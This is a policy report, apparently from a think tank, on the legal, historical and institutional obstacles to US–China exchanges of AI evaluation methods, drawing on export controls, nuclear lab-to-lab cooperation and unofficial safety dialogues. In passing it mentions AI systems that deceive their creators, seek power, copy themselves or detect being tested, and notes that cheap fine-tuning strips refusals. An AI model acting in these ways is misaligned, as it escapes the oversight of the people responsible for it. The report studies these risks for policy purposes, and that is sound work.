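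The Entity List restriction may widen again in January 2027. In September 2025 BIS extended it to organisations at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. China also has a list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send goods and technology with military uses. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November. Both suspensions end at about the same time, so lawyers who approve a delegation in December may have to check its members again a few weeks later.

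### The restriction on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

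On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners that used Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). He relied on the Commerce Department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and BIS's power to require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

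According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

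In parallel tests of closed models, a Chinese tester who sent questions to an American model through its public service would be receiving an export under Lutnick's reading of the law, but not under BIS's older reading. Lutnick withdrew the letter, but that did not settle which reading is right.

A similar letter could also stop an exchange without warning. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June action had no interagency review and required none (S&P Global, 2026). The Treasury could spend months negotiating a joint test, and the Commerce Department could then interrupt it in a day.

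### Classified, nuclear and company secrets

The exclusion for published material applies only to unclassified information, so a leak of the classified cyber benchmark would not make it legal to share. The agency that classified it would have to declassify the relevant part or formally approve its disclosure to China. A CAISI employee who has worked on the benchmark also could not describe it from memory.

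BIS leaves technology for producing nuclear weapons material to the Energy Department, which controls it under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if no one has marked it secret. Graded answers from an AI evaluation on nuclear weapons could therefore be secret.

CAISI also holds information that belongs to developers. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The simplest solution is to get the developer's consent. OpenAI, for example, could let CAISI describe how it tested a model but not how the model performed. CAISI has a practical reason to ask even when the law is unclear, because it depends on developers' goodwill.

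### The science agreement

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement probably won't work as the legal basis for an exchange, though it looks like the natural choice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* describes it as the umbrella agreement for the US government's scientific work with China. Its estimated 40 sub-agreements include some on standards and metrology, the science of measurement, which is NIST's field.

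The two governments amended the agreement on 13 December 2024 and extended it for five years from 27 August 2024 (Lan 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). McKenzie (2024), citing the State Department, reports that the new version covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. American officials count AI among those technologies. Someone could argue that statistical methods for testing are basic research and that testing a model is not developing it, but neither argument would easily cover a test of a frontier model's hacking ability.

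According to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, the agreement now covers only cooperation between governments, and American agencies must clear projects internally beforehand. The agreement would therefore not protect companies such as Anthropic, and it might not protect a Chinese institute unless the institute took part on its government's behalf.

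The post also describes a translation problem that could affect joint software. The English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a term for lower-ranking rules. According to the post, a minor Chinese rule could then override the agreement's terms on who owns jointly developed technology. Ownership would matter much less if the two sides published their test software under an open licence from the start.

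Neither government has to use this agreement. They held the Geneva talks and the September 2026 dialogue as separate diplomatic arrangements, and they could set up a testing exchange the same way.

### What Chinese testers could say

Chinese law leaves more to officials' judgment than US law does. The Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by how much harm its misuse could cause and restricts the transfer of "important data" abroad. The State Secrets Law forbids giving classified material to foreigners without approval. Since its revision in 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has also covered unclassified documents and data that bear on national security.

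A tester at Shanghai AI Laboratory would struggle to apply these categories. A log of a Chinese model's attempts to break into a simulated power company might be an ordinary research record, or officials might later decide that it revealed a weakness in Chinese systems. An American tester has similar worries about classified material but can at least check whether a log is classified.

The Data Security Law also bars people in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. CAISI does not enforce laws, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which does, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might ask for approval anyway.

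China also controls technology exports, under regulations from the State Council, the country's cabinet. The commerce ministry takes the lead, but Asia Society's analysts write that higher-ranking bodies such as the state planning commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security. A Chinese tester could therefore get the commerce ministry's approval and still face objections from a higher-ranking body. Testers at state institutes would probably also need approval for foreign travel, which is another reason to begin exchanges in writing.

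### Handing over a published test

CAISI could send its version of the Cybench hacking tasks to every CnAISDA member, including the Beijing Academy, without a licence because that version is already public on GitHub. BIS still controls some published encryption software unless it meets extra conditions, so a lawyer should check any code-breaking exercises first.

Discussing the files needs more care. If a CAISI tester explained which tasks best separate strong models from weak ones, that explanation would not count as published just because the tasks were. CAISI could avoid the problem by publishing written notes before the meeting and answering questions from them.

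A Chinese institute can easily receive the files, but sending back results raises legal questions. It could probably share a French open-weight model's score on public tasks without trouble, though it would need approval to send records from tests of an unreleased Chinese model.

### Handing over an unpublished elicitation guide

Now suppose CAISI has an internal guide to getting the best performance from AI agents in hacking tests, based partly on work with American developers. (The guide is invented.) Before sharing it, CAISI would have to:

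1. Remove anything classified, and remove anything confidential to a developer or get the developer's consent.
2. Decide whether the rest is technology in the legal sense. General advice such as "allow ten attempts" probably isn't. Detailed instructions for building the software around an agent probably are.
3. Check whether an exclusion applies. CAISI could publish the guide, share it as a draft that it really intends to publish, or use the relevant parts in drafting a public standard.
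4. If none applies, ask BIS how it classifies the guide and whether the recipient needs a licence. For the Beijing Academy the answer would almost certainly be a refusal.

Evaluators can comply most easily by publishing, but then criminals and every rival developer get the information too. The law makes it hardest to share something only with Chinese evaluators.

A Chinese institute with a similar guide would have to ask several authorities the same questions at once, and it would be less sure that one agency's answer would bind the others.

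### Permission or new authority?

CAISI needs no new statute to compare methods with foreign testers, and it already does so with Britain under an agreement between the two institutes. Most of what it could usefully share at first is either public or not "technology" under export controls, so the main obstacle is getting permission from its superiors in the Commerce Department and the White House to talk to China. Unpublished technical material may fall under the export controls that BIS administers, but BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary could direct both.

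More ambitious plans would require new authority. For instance, CAISI could not order a developer to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased model unless Congress gave it that power.

Chinese evaluators need permission more than American ones do, because they could be punished under broader laws. Verbal approval from one ministry would be weak protection if the security services later objected. The two governments could reduce this risk by attaching a list of approved topics, and of the institutes allowed to discuss them, to the record of their AI dialogue. An evaluator accused of saying too much could then point to a document that both governments had agreed to.

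## What happened when rival states shared nuclear safety knowledge?

The United States has twice shared nuclear safety knowledge with a rival in ways that resemble an exchange of AI testing methods. In the 1960s it publicly described the electronic locks it was putting on nuclear weapons, partly so the Soviet Union would hear about them, but it later refused to help China with the same kind of lock. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material until accusations of Chinese espionage ended the contacts. Nobody has shown that the sharing gave away a weapons secret in either case.

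### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer who seizes the weapon cannot use it. In 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up an urgent plan to fit these locks to American weapons in Europe. His plan appears in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

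By the usual account, the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons by discussing them in public. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained their purpose at an arms-control conference in Michigan in December 1962, but the engineering details stayed secret. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States stood to gain if the Soviet Union copied the idea. It is hard to say how much the speech changed, because Soviet designers had their own reasons to want such locks and could have thought of them independently.

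In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, travelling as a private citizen (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos analysed. They also asked for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. US Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

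The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason for the United States to refuse to share weapon locks with China. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty, and it already controlled the weapons the locks would have gone on. American secrecy law, which covers information about weapon design, was probably a better reason.

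Weapon safety came up again in 1994, when Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China seemed to rely on careful procedures because its warheads lacked built-in protection against accidents. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks. If they were right, the American refusal had only delayed the locks and lost Washington a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons. Hecker wanted a joint programme to include weapon safety, but the State Department limited the first stage to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

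### What the laboratories did together

Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the laboratory programme, so he is well informed but not neutral. He describes years of contact before any official programme. Chinese scientists toured Los Alamos from 1978, and five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990. Three of the five had ties to American intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew it.

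*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the official programme from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts. Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, another of the three American weapons laboratories. Six US agencies supervised the work. Both sides also brought in civilian institutes. Hecker regretted this because Los Alamos lost its close ties to the Chinese weapons scientists.

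The approved topics were:

- protecting nuclear material and keeping track of it
- technology for verifying agreements
- cooperative monitoring
- export control
- energy and the environment

The United States and China began holding workshops in 1996 and started joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how cameras, measuring instruments and records could form one system for guarding nuclear material.

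The Americans withheld information on weapon design and weapon safety, and the programme left out the basic physics that the Chinese weapons scientists most wanted to discuss. The Energy Department also turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had already visited China's test site at Lop Nur.

The programme's results are clearest on the civilian side. Contacts between the American laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes, which began in the 1980s, helped China build its system for accounting for nuclear material. Hecker believes that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, but he also writes that the Americans cannot be sure how much of what they shared the defence complex adopted, because they lost contact with it.

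### The espionage allegations

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October it widened the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories because of evidence an informant had brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. The evidence indicated that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information about six other warheads.

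The committee unanimously approved its classified report on 30 December 1998 and released a public version on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The report concluded that China had "stolen design information" on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming the Department of Energy*, Republican leaders used this finding to argue for overhauling the department, which ran the laboratories.

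In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer but never with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

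There is good evidence that China stole US nuclear secrets. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88 warhead. It found that this had probably sped up parts of China's programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also saw value in contacts between the laboratories and asked for a separate assessment of them.

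Critics attacked the committee's account of the damage. Two senior Energy Department officials gave starkly conflicting assessments, and the committee relied heavily on the more alarming one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*. Two Democrats on the committee, Norman Dicks and John Spratt, voted for the report but criticised its reliance on worst-case scenarios. "There are statements in the report that will not bear scrutiny," Spratt said, according to the Arms Control Association. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he dismissed as unfounded a rumour that China had obtained American encryption from a crashed satellite, but accepted that companies investigating rocket failures had transferred technology without a licence.

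The sharpest academic reply came from Stanford University. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) faulted the committee's facts and evidence. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had worked with Chinese scientists for decades, also complained that the committee had counted the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits (*Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*).

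### Did the exchange itself leak?

The Cox committee suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper control. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford chapter on the exchange, disagreed. The abstract of *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* states that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning.

China also cannot have learned those secrets from the workshops or joint projects, because the informant produced his evidence in 1995, before the first workshop. But Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s, so the dates do not rule out a careless remark on one of those visits. Hecker notes that nobody has proved the accusations about Los Alamos in nearly thirty years. This does not clear the laboratory, because investigators never established publicly where the W-88 information came from.

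The programme ended despite the controls. US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

### Why the contacts did not fully recover

By late 2003 both governments were willing to talk again. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, wanted a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many officials that only China had gained.

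The Chinese would not give way, partly because the report had hurt them too. Hu Side, who had led China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker that many Chinese people believed the accusations and looked down on their own bomb designers as copycats. The government tried to help by holding a gala to honour the designers.

Civilian cooperation resumed, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics American laboratories helped improve protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. China later opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, built in cooperation with the United States. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

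After the break with Los Alamos, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian weapons institutes. That work had begun in the early 1990s, was mostly on science relevant to weapons, and was still going on in 2020. With the break, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

### What today's writers take from this

Hecker thinks the 1990s cooperation was right and that the Cox Report did more harm than good. He compares the report with *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report that accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. *Containment Breach* would presumably count the 1990s cooperation as an early case of the same mistake. Each side tends to pass over the other's valid point. China did steal weapons information, and the joint work did improve the security of nuclear material that terrorists might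 otherwise have taken.

In 2014, Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear weapons, proposed as a compromise that the laboratory exchanges resume with less sensitive activities that both sides agreed were useful, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). For AI, MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 nuclear understanding rather than these exchanges.

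In 2020, Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reviewed the semi-official nuclear dialogues between the US and China and found that they had clarified doctrine and terminology but had not led to lasting changes in policy. An exchange between AI testers that achieved only this could still be worth having, since neither country has settled on its own terms for AI testing.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

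Governments ran the nuclear laboratories, so the US government could decide what its scientists discussed. CAISI, however, would need private developers' consent to share much of what it knows. Companies can also cause political trouble for these exchanges. The Cox inquiry started with two satellite manufacturers and reached the laboratories within four months. If Congress widened its questions about Nvidia in the same way, AI testers could be investigated over a scandal they had no part in.

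AI also advances much faster. The laboratories needed 47 months to get from Einhorn's letter to the demonstration in Beijing. The British institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in 47 months, so a test agreed at the start would be useless by the end.

Hecker believes the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and checked their work than in particular weapons secrets, because knowledge of such practices does not go out of date. An exchange of AI testing methods would offer the same kind of knowledge. An American official might reasonably worry more about teaching a Chinese institute how to run a good evaluation team than about revealing a recent test score.

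The biggest difference from nuclear safety is that AI safety techniques, such as new ways of eliciting a model's abilities, often improve the model, whereas locks and better plutonium inventories do not make a bomb more powerful.

Even with nuclear weapons, though, safety and capability were sometimes hard to separate. In October 1994, Hecker's hosts at China's main weapons laboratory told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out one that week without telling him. According to Zhang's later history of the Chinese tests, the test was meant to demonstrate the principles of more advanced warheads, which eventually let China put several warheads on one missile.

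The two sides also wanted different things from the exchange. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of his laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks, and that the rest would gain more from cooperation in basic science. CAISI should expect a similar mismatch. Chinese testers may be much more interested in elicitation than in reporting forms, so American officials need to decide before the first meeting how they will answer requests to cooperate on elicitation.

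McNaughton's speech about the locks is a better model for a first exchange than the laboratory programme, because it gave Soviet engineers a useful idea and required no visits, shared equipment or trust. CAISI could do the same by publishing a good test design and inviting Chinese institutes to build their own version. If the two governments later want testers to work together, they could learn from General Qian's letter and record what both sides gained after each meeting, since it is much easier to agree that an exchange was useful before a scandal than after one.

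## What do American and Chinese researchers already do together outside government?

Since 2023, American and Chinese researchers have agreed in writing on which dangers to test for, drawn up shared research priorities and tested one another's models after release, all without a government programme. Their joint output is mostly statements and reports. One side usually runs the tests alone, and joint tests of dangerous abilities are hard to find.

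### Five dialogues and their statements

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum organises. Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Participants have signed a statement at every meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

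| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proof from developers that their systems will not cross those red lines, and research into verifying such claims |
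| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory evaluation and red-teaming, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could help to verify |
| London, April 2026 | Better evaluation capacity and safeguards against AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse |

The Venice statement, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers prove their safety claims to their own government. This suits rivals well because no American company would have to open a model to Chinese inspectors. Countries could then enforce the arrangement on each other, for instance by letting only compliant companies sell in their markets.

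The scientists backed a ban on models that "enable" biological weapons but didn't settle the harder question evaluators face, which is how much help is too much, and for whom. The London signatories did warn that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, a prediction that anyone can check.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, one of the CnAISDA members that test models, signed the Shanghai statement, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic. So people close to testing in both countries have at least debated the same text. No CAISI official signed any of the first four statements.

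### Shared research priorities

Singapore has hosted a broader effort. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, drew on experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Participants from 13 countries met for a second conference on 18–19 May 2026, three days after Trump left Beijing, and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

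Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work for Chinese organisations, including Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and four work for American ones. The other contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. All of them took part as individuals. The British, Korean and Japanese institutes each had a contributor, but CAISI did not.

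Much of the document concerns evaluation. The contributors want:

- harder tests of hacking ability
- more studies of how much a model actually helps a would-be attacker
- tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested
- safety benchmarks in many languages
- evaluation reports that record how the tester set up the system

Citing Bucknall and colleagues, the Consensus also lists risk evaluation among the subjects on which competitors can cooperate without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Employees of Huawei and OpenAI contributed to the document, which is some progress.

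Evaluators need more than a list of priorities to run a test. The companion report on AI agents comes closer to the guidance they need, because it sets out ten principles for managing agents and compares what the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union have written about each one. American and Chinese officials who wanted to agree on vocabulary could start there.

Chinese scientists also contribute to Western-led work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi among its contributors. Yao and Zeng also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, along with a biosafety specialist from Tianjin University. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, co-wrote the Oxford paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) with 28 others. Chinese participants are a small minority in each case, and the documents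 are reviews or statements that report no new measurements.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI most often turns discussions into something testers could use. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise, and part of its job is to explain China to foreigners. The contents page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists an analysis of the third version of TC260's safety framework, published in September just before Xi met Trump, and a 2026 edition of its yearly survey of Chinese safety work. In July it brought Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson to a forum in Shanghai with Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan.

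It also brings foreign advice to Chinese developers. In November Concordia and Z.ai published their rules for open-weight releases (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). They had discussed the subject at a workshop in Paris and at one in Shanghai that Concordia ran with FAR.AI, a Western safety research group. Stephen Casper of Harvard, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, commented on the text.

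The framework's central argument is that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, so the test results that trigger extra caution must be lower than for a closed model. The framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. That omission is debatable, because the framework also warns that ordinary retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

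There are signs that Z.ai has acted on these ideas. In September, Concordia's newsletter covered a staged release of the company's newer model, GLM-5.3, and the scheme prescribes holding back part of a release for models of moderate risk. Z.ai may also have had commercial reasons. But this is a rare case where outside researchers can plausibly claim some influence on a Chinese company's release decision.

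This work is vulnerable because it depends on very few people. Tse signed the Shanghai statement and the biosecurity statement, sits on the Singapore steering committee, and co-wrote both the Oxford paper and the Z.ai framework. If Concordia fell out of favour with the Chinese government, several of these projects would lose their Chinese partner at once.

### Western tests of Chinese models

Open weights let Western researchers test Chinese models without asking anyone. In April 2026 a team with members from Brown University, the research centre Constellation and Anthropic's fellowship programme published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises the work. The team compared the model with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in four areas:

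- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- hacking
- political censorship
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended

Kimi K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of the two American models, but it refused significantly fewer of the weapons-related requests. The team concluded that the model might help malicious people make weapons.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to show how cheaply someone could turn it to harmful use. The computing cost less than $500, so Kimi's low refusal rate mainly helps people who don't know how to retrain a model. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights matters much more for a skilled group.

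Chinese readers may doubt that the evaluation was neutral, given its link with Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and supports tighter chip controls. But they can check the results because they have the same model. The results were also soon out of date, once Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The British and American institutes tested the new model's hacking ability the same month.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Ajay Agarwal (2026) examined the new model's honesty, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and awareness of being tested, among other things. He ran it both on Moonshot's hosted service, with step-by-step reasoning on and the company's filter active, and from the published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. He put GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through the same procedure at the same time, which helps show whether an odd result comes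 from the model or the test.

The two set-ups cover people who use Moonshot's service and people who download the model. But the host, the reasoning and the filter all differ between the set-ups, so a difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is also a poor stand-in for frontier American models.

Other outside groups grade companies instead of models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek (China), xAI (United States) and Mistral (Europe). Anthropic has the highest overall grade, while OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly because it runs a wider range of evaluations. Companies get credit for openness, so one that tests carefully but publishes little can score badly.

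### Chinese tests of American models

Concordia assesses American models roughly as CAISI assesses Chinese ones. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces its monitoring platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks the risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

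In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia repeatedly evaluates American and Chinese models by the same standard, which is the closest either country has come to producing a shared benchmark. But Concordia is a Chinese organisation, and American developers have no obligation to consider its results. DeepSeek's models would make an easy cross-check, since both CAISI and Concordia have assessed them. If their results differed widely, each would have a reason to examine the other's method.

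Chinese laboratories also borrow Western methods from publications. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk analysis that builds on Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the American evaluator METR when it explains what frontier risks are. The researchers' tests included whether models can copy themselves.

### What keeps the work small

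Unofficial testers almost always start after a model is released. A Western group can download Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot publishes it, but learns nothing about what Moonshot is training now. Chinese researchers have less to work with, because the leading American developers don't release their models' weights. The think tank asked Anthropic for access to its newest model at a meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused, according to The JOAI's *Anthropic refuses AI model access as Trump and Xi meet*.

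Governments can also cut off existing access. For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would have stopped any foreign researcher from studying Fable or Mythos. China introduced its own new AI export controls in the autumn. Concordia concluded in its newsletter in October that the controls would not end open-weight releases, which Western testers depend on for their work.

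Sanctions seem to affect who attends these meetings. Leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the Beijing and Venice statements in 2024. Nobody from the academy signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, the year it went on the Entity List. Its absence may have another cause, but a Western organiser worried about legal risk would have had a reason not to invite it.

Visas are another obstacle. In 2020 a presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's military-civil fusion programme from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. The five IDAIS meetings and the two Singapore conferences all took place outside the United States. Visa trouble may be one reason, though Britain and Singapore were also keen to host.

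Funding is harder to trace. After *Containment Breach*, a university that planned a joint project with Tsinghua on test methods could expect hard questions from the agencies that fund its laboratories. A statement drafted over three days in Venice raises few such problems, which may partly explain why there are more statements than joint experiments.

### Do Chinese participants speak freely?

American sceptics doubt that any Chinese expert is unofficial. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party removes the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector. On this view, a professor at an unofficial dialogue may be repeating the government's position or reporting back to officials.

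Chinese scientists have publicly voiced alarm about AI. Zeng Yi signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. According to MIRI, he told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The Singapore Consensus, which had contributors from Alibaba and Huawei, links open-weight models to many misuse incidents, although such models are a Chinese speciality. Its contributors may not have agreed with every sentence. These examples suggest that Chinese experts can discuss AI risk fairly openly.

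Chinese researchers may still be unable to admit that a particular Chinese laboratory failed a test for dangerous capabilities, which is the kind of result an American tester would most like to hear about. Chinese law on state secrets and data gives them good reasons to keep quiet. American company staff face similar limits for commercial reasons.

These exchanges seem to reach decision-makers more easily in China than in the United States. After the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng are all in CnAISDA's leadership, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Concordia says that other Chinese scholars who favour exchanges on evaluation do not speak for the government but help shape the domestic debate. The American participants are mostly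 professors, company staff and people from non-profit groups, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of listening to them.

### Did any of it change official policy?

The strongest claim of influence concerns the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has covered AI in national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks of May 2024. That is plausible, and the 2024 nuclear understanding fits the dialogue's subject. But MacCarthy and Schonander want more such dialogue, so they may overstate its influence, and the Geneva talks achieved little.

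CnAISDA may be another case. The Venice signatories urged states to support AI safety institutes, and five months later China had a body that presented itself as one, with three of those signatories among its leaders. Its founders had been working towards an institute for years, so they probably didn't get the idea in Venice, but the dialogue may have helped them argue for it in China.

In 2026, both unofficial researchers and government officials were concerned about criminals and terrorists using AI. Brookings published a report on a common understanding of AI risks from such groups, the London signatories warned about them in April, and Bessent gave them as the reason for an AI protocol in May. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials were considering three subjects: failures of frontier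 models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open models. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is a simpler explanation for the officials' interest than the scholars' work.

There is better evidence of the limits of these exchanges. Official talks stopped for two years after Geneva, while scientists met in Venice, Shanghai, Singapore and London. Scott Singer, in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), explains that Washington had been relaxed about including China in safety talks partly because it was confident of its lead. That changed when DeepSeek's model appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek's success seems to have affected American policy more than all the scientists' statements together.

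Governments and experts also have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The American delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth.

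Some unofficial work is done mainly so that it is ready when officials want it. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly writes that around the time of the May summit, his American institute held quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control of AI. He calls this the kind of foundation that serious dialogue needs, but gives no example of a method that either side learned.

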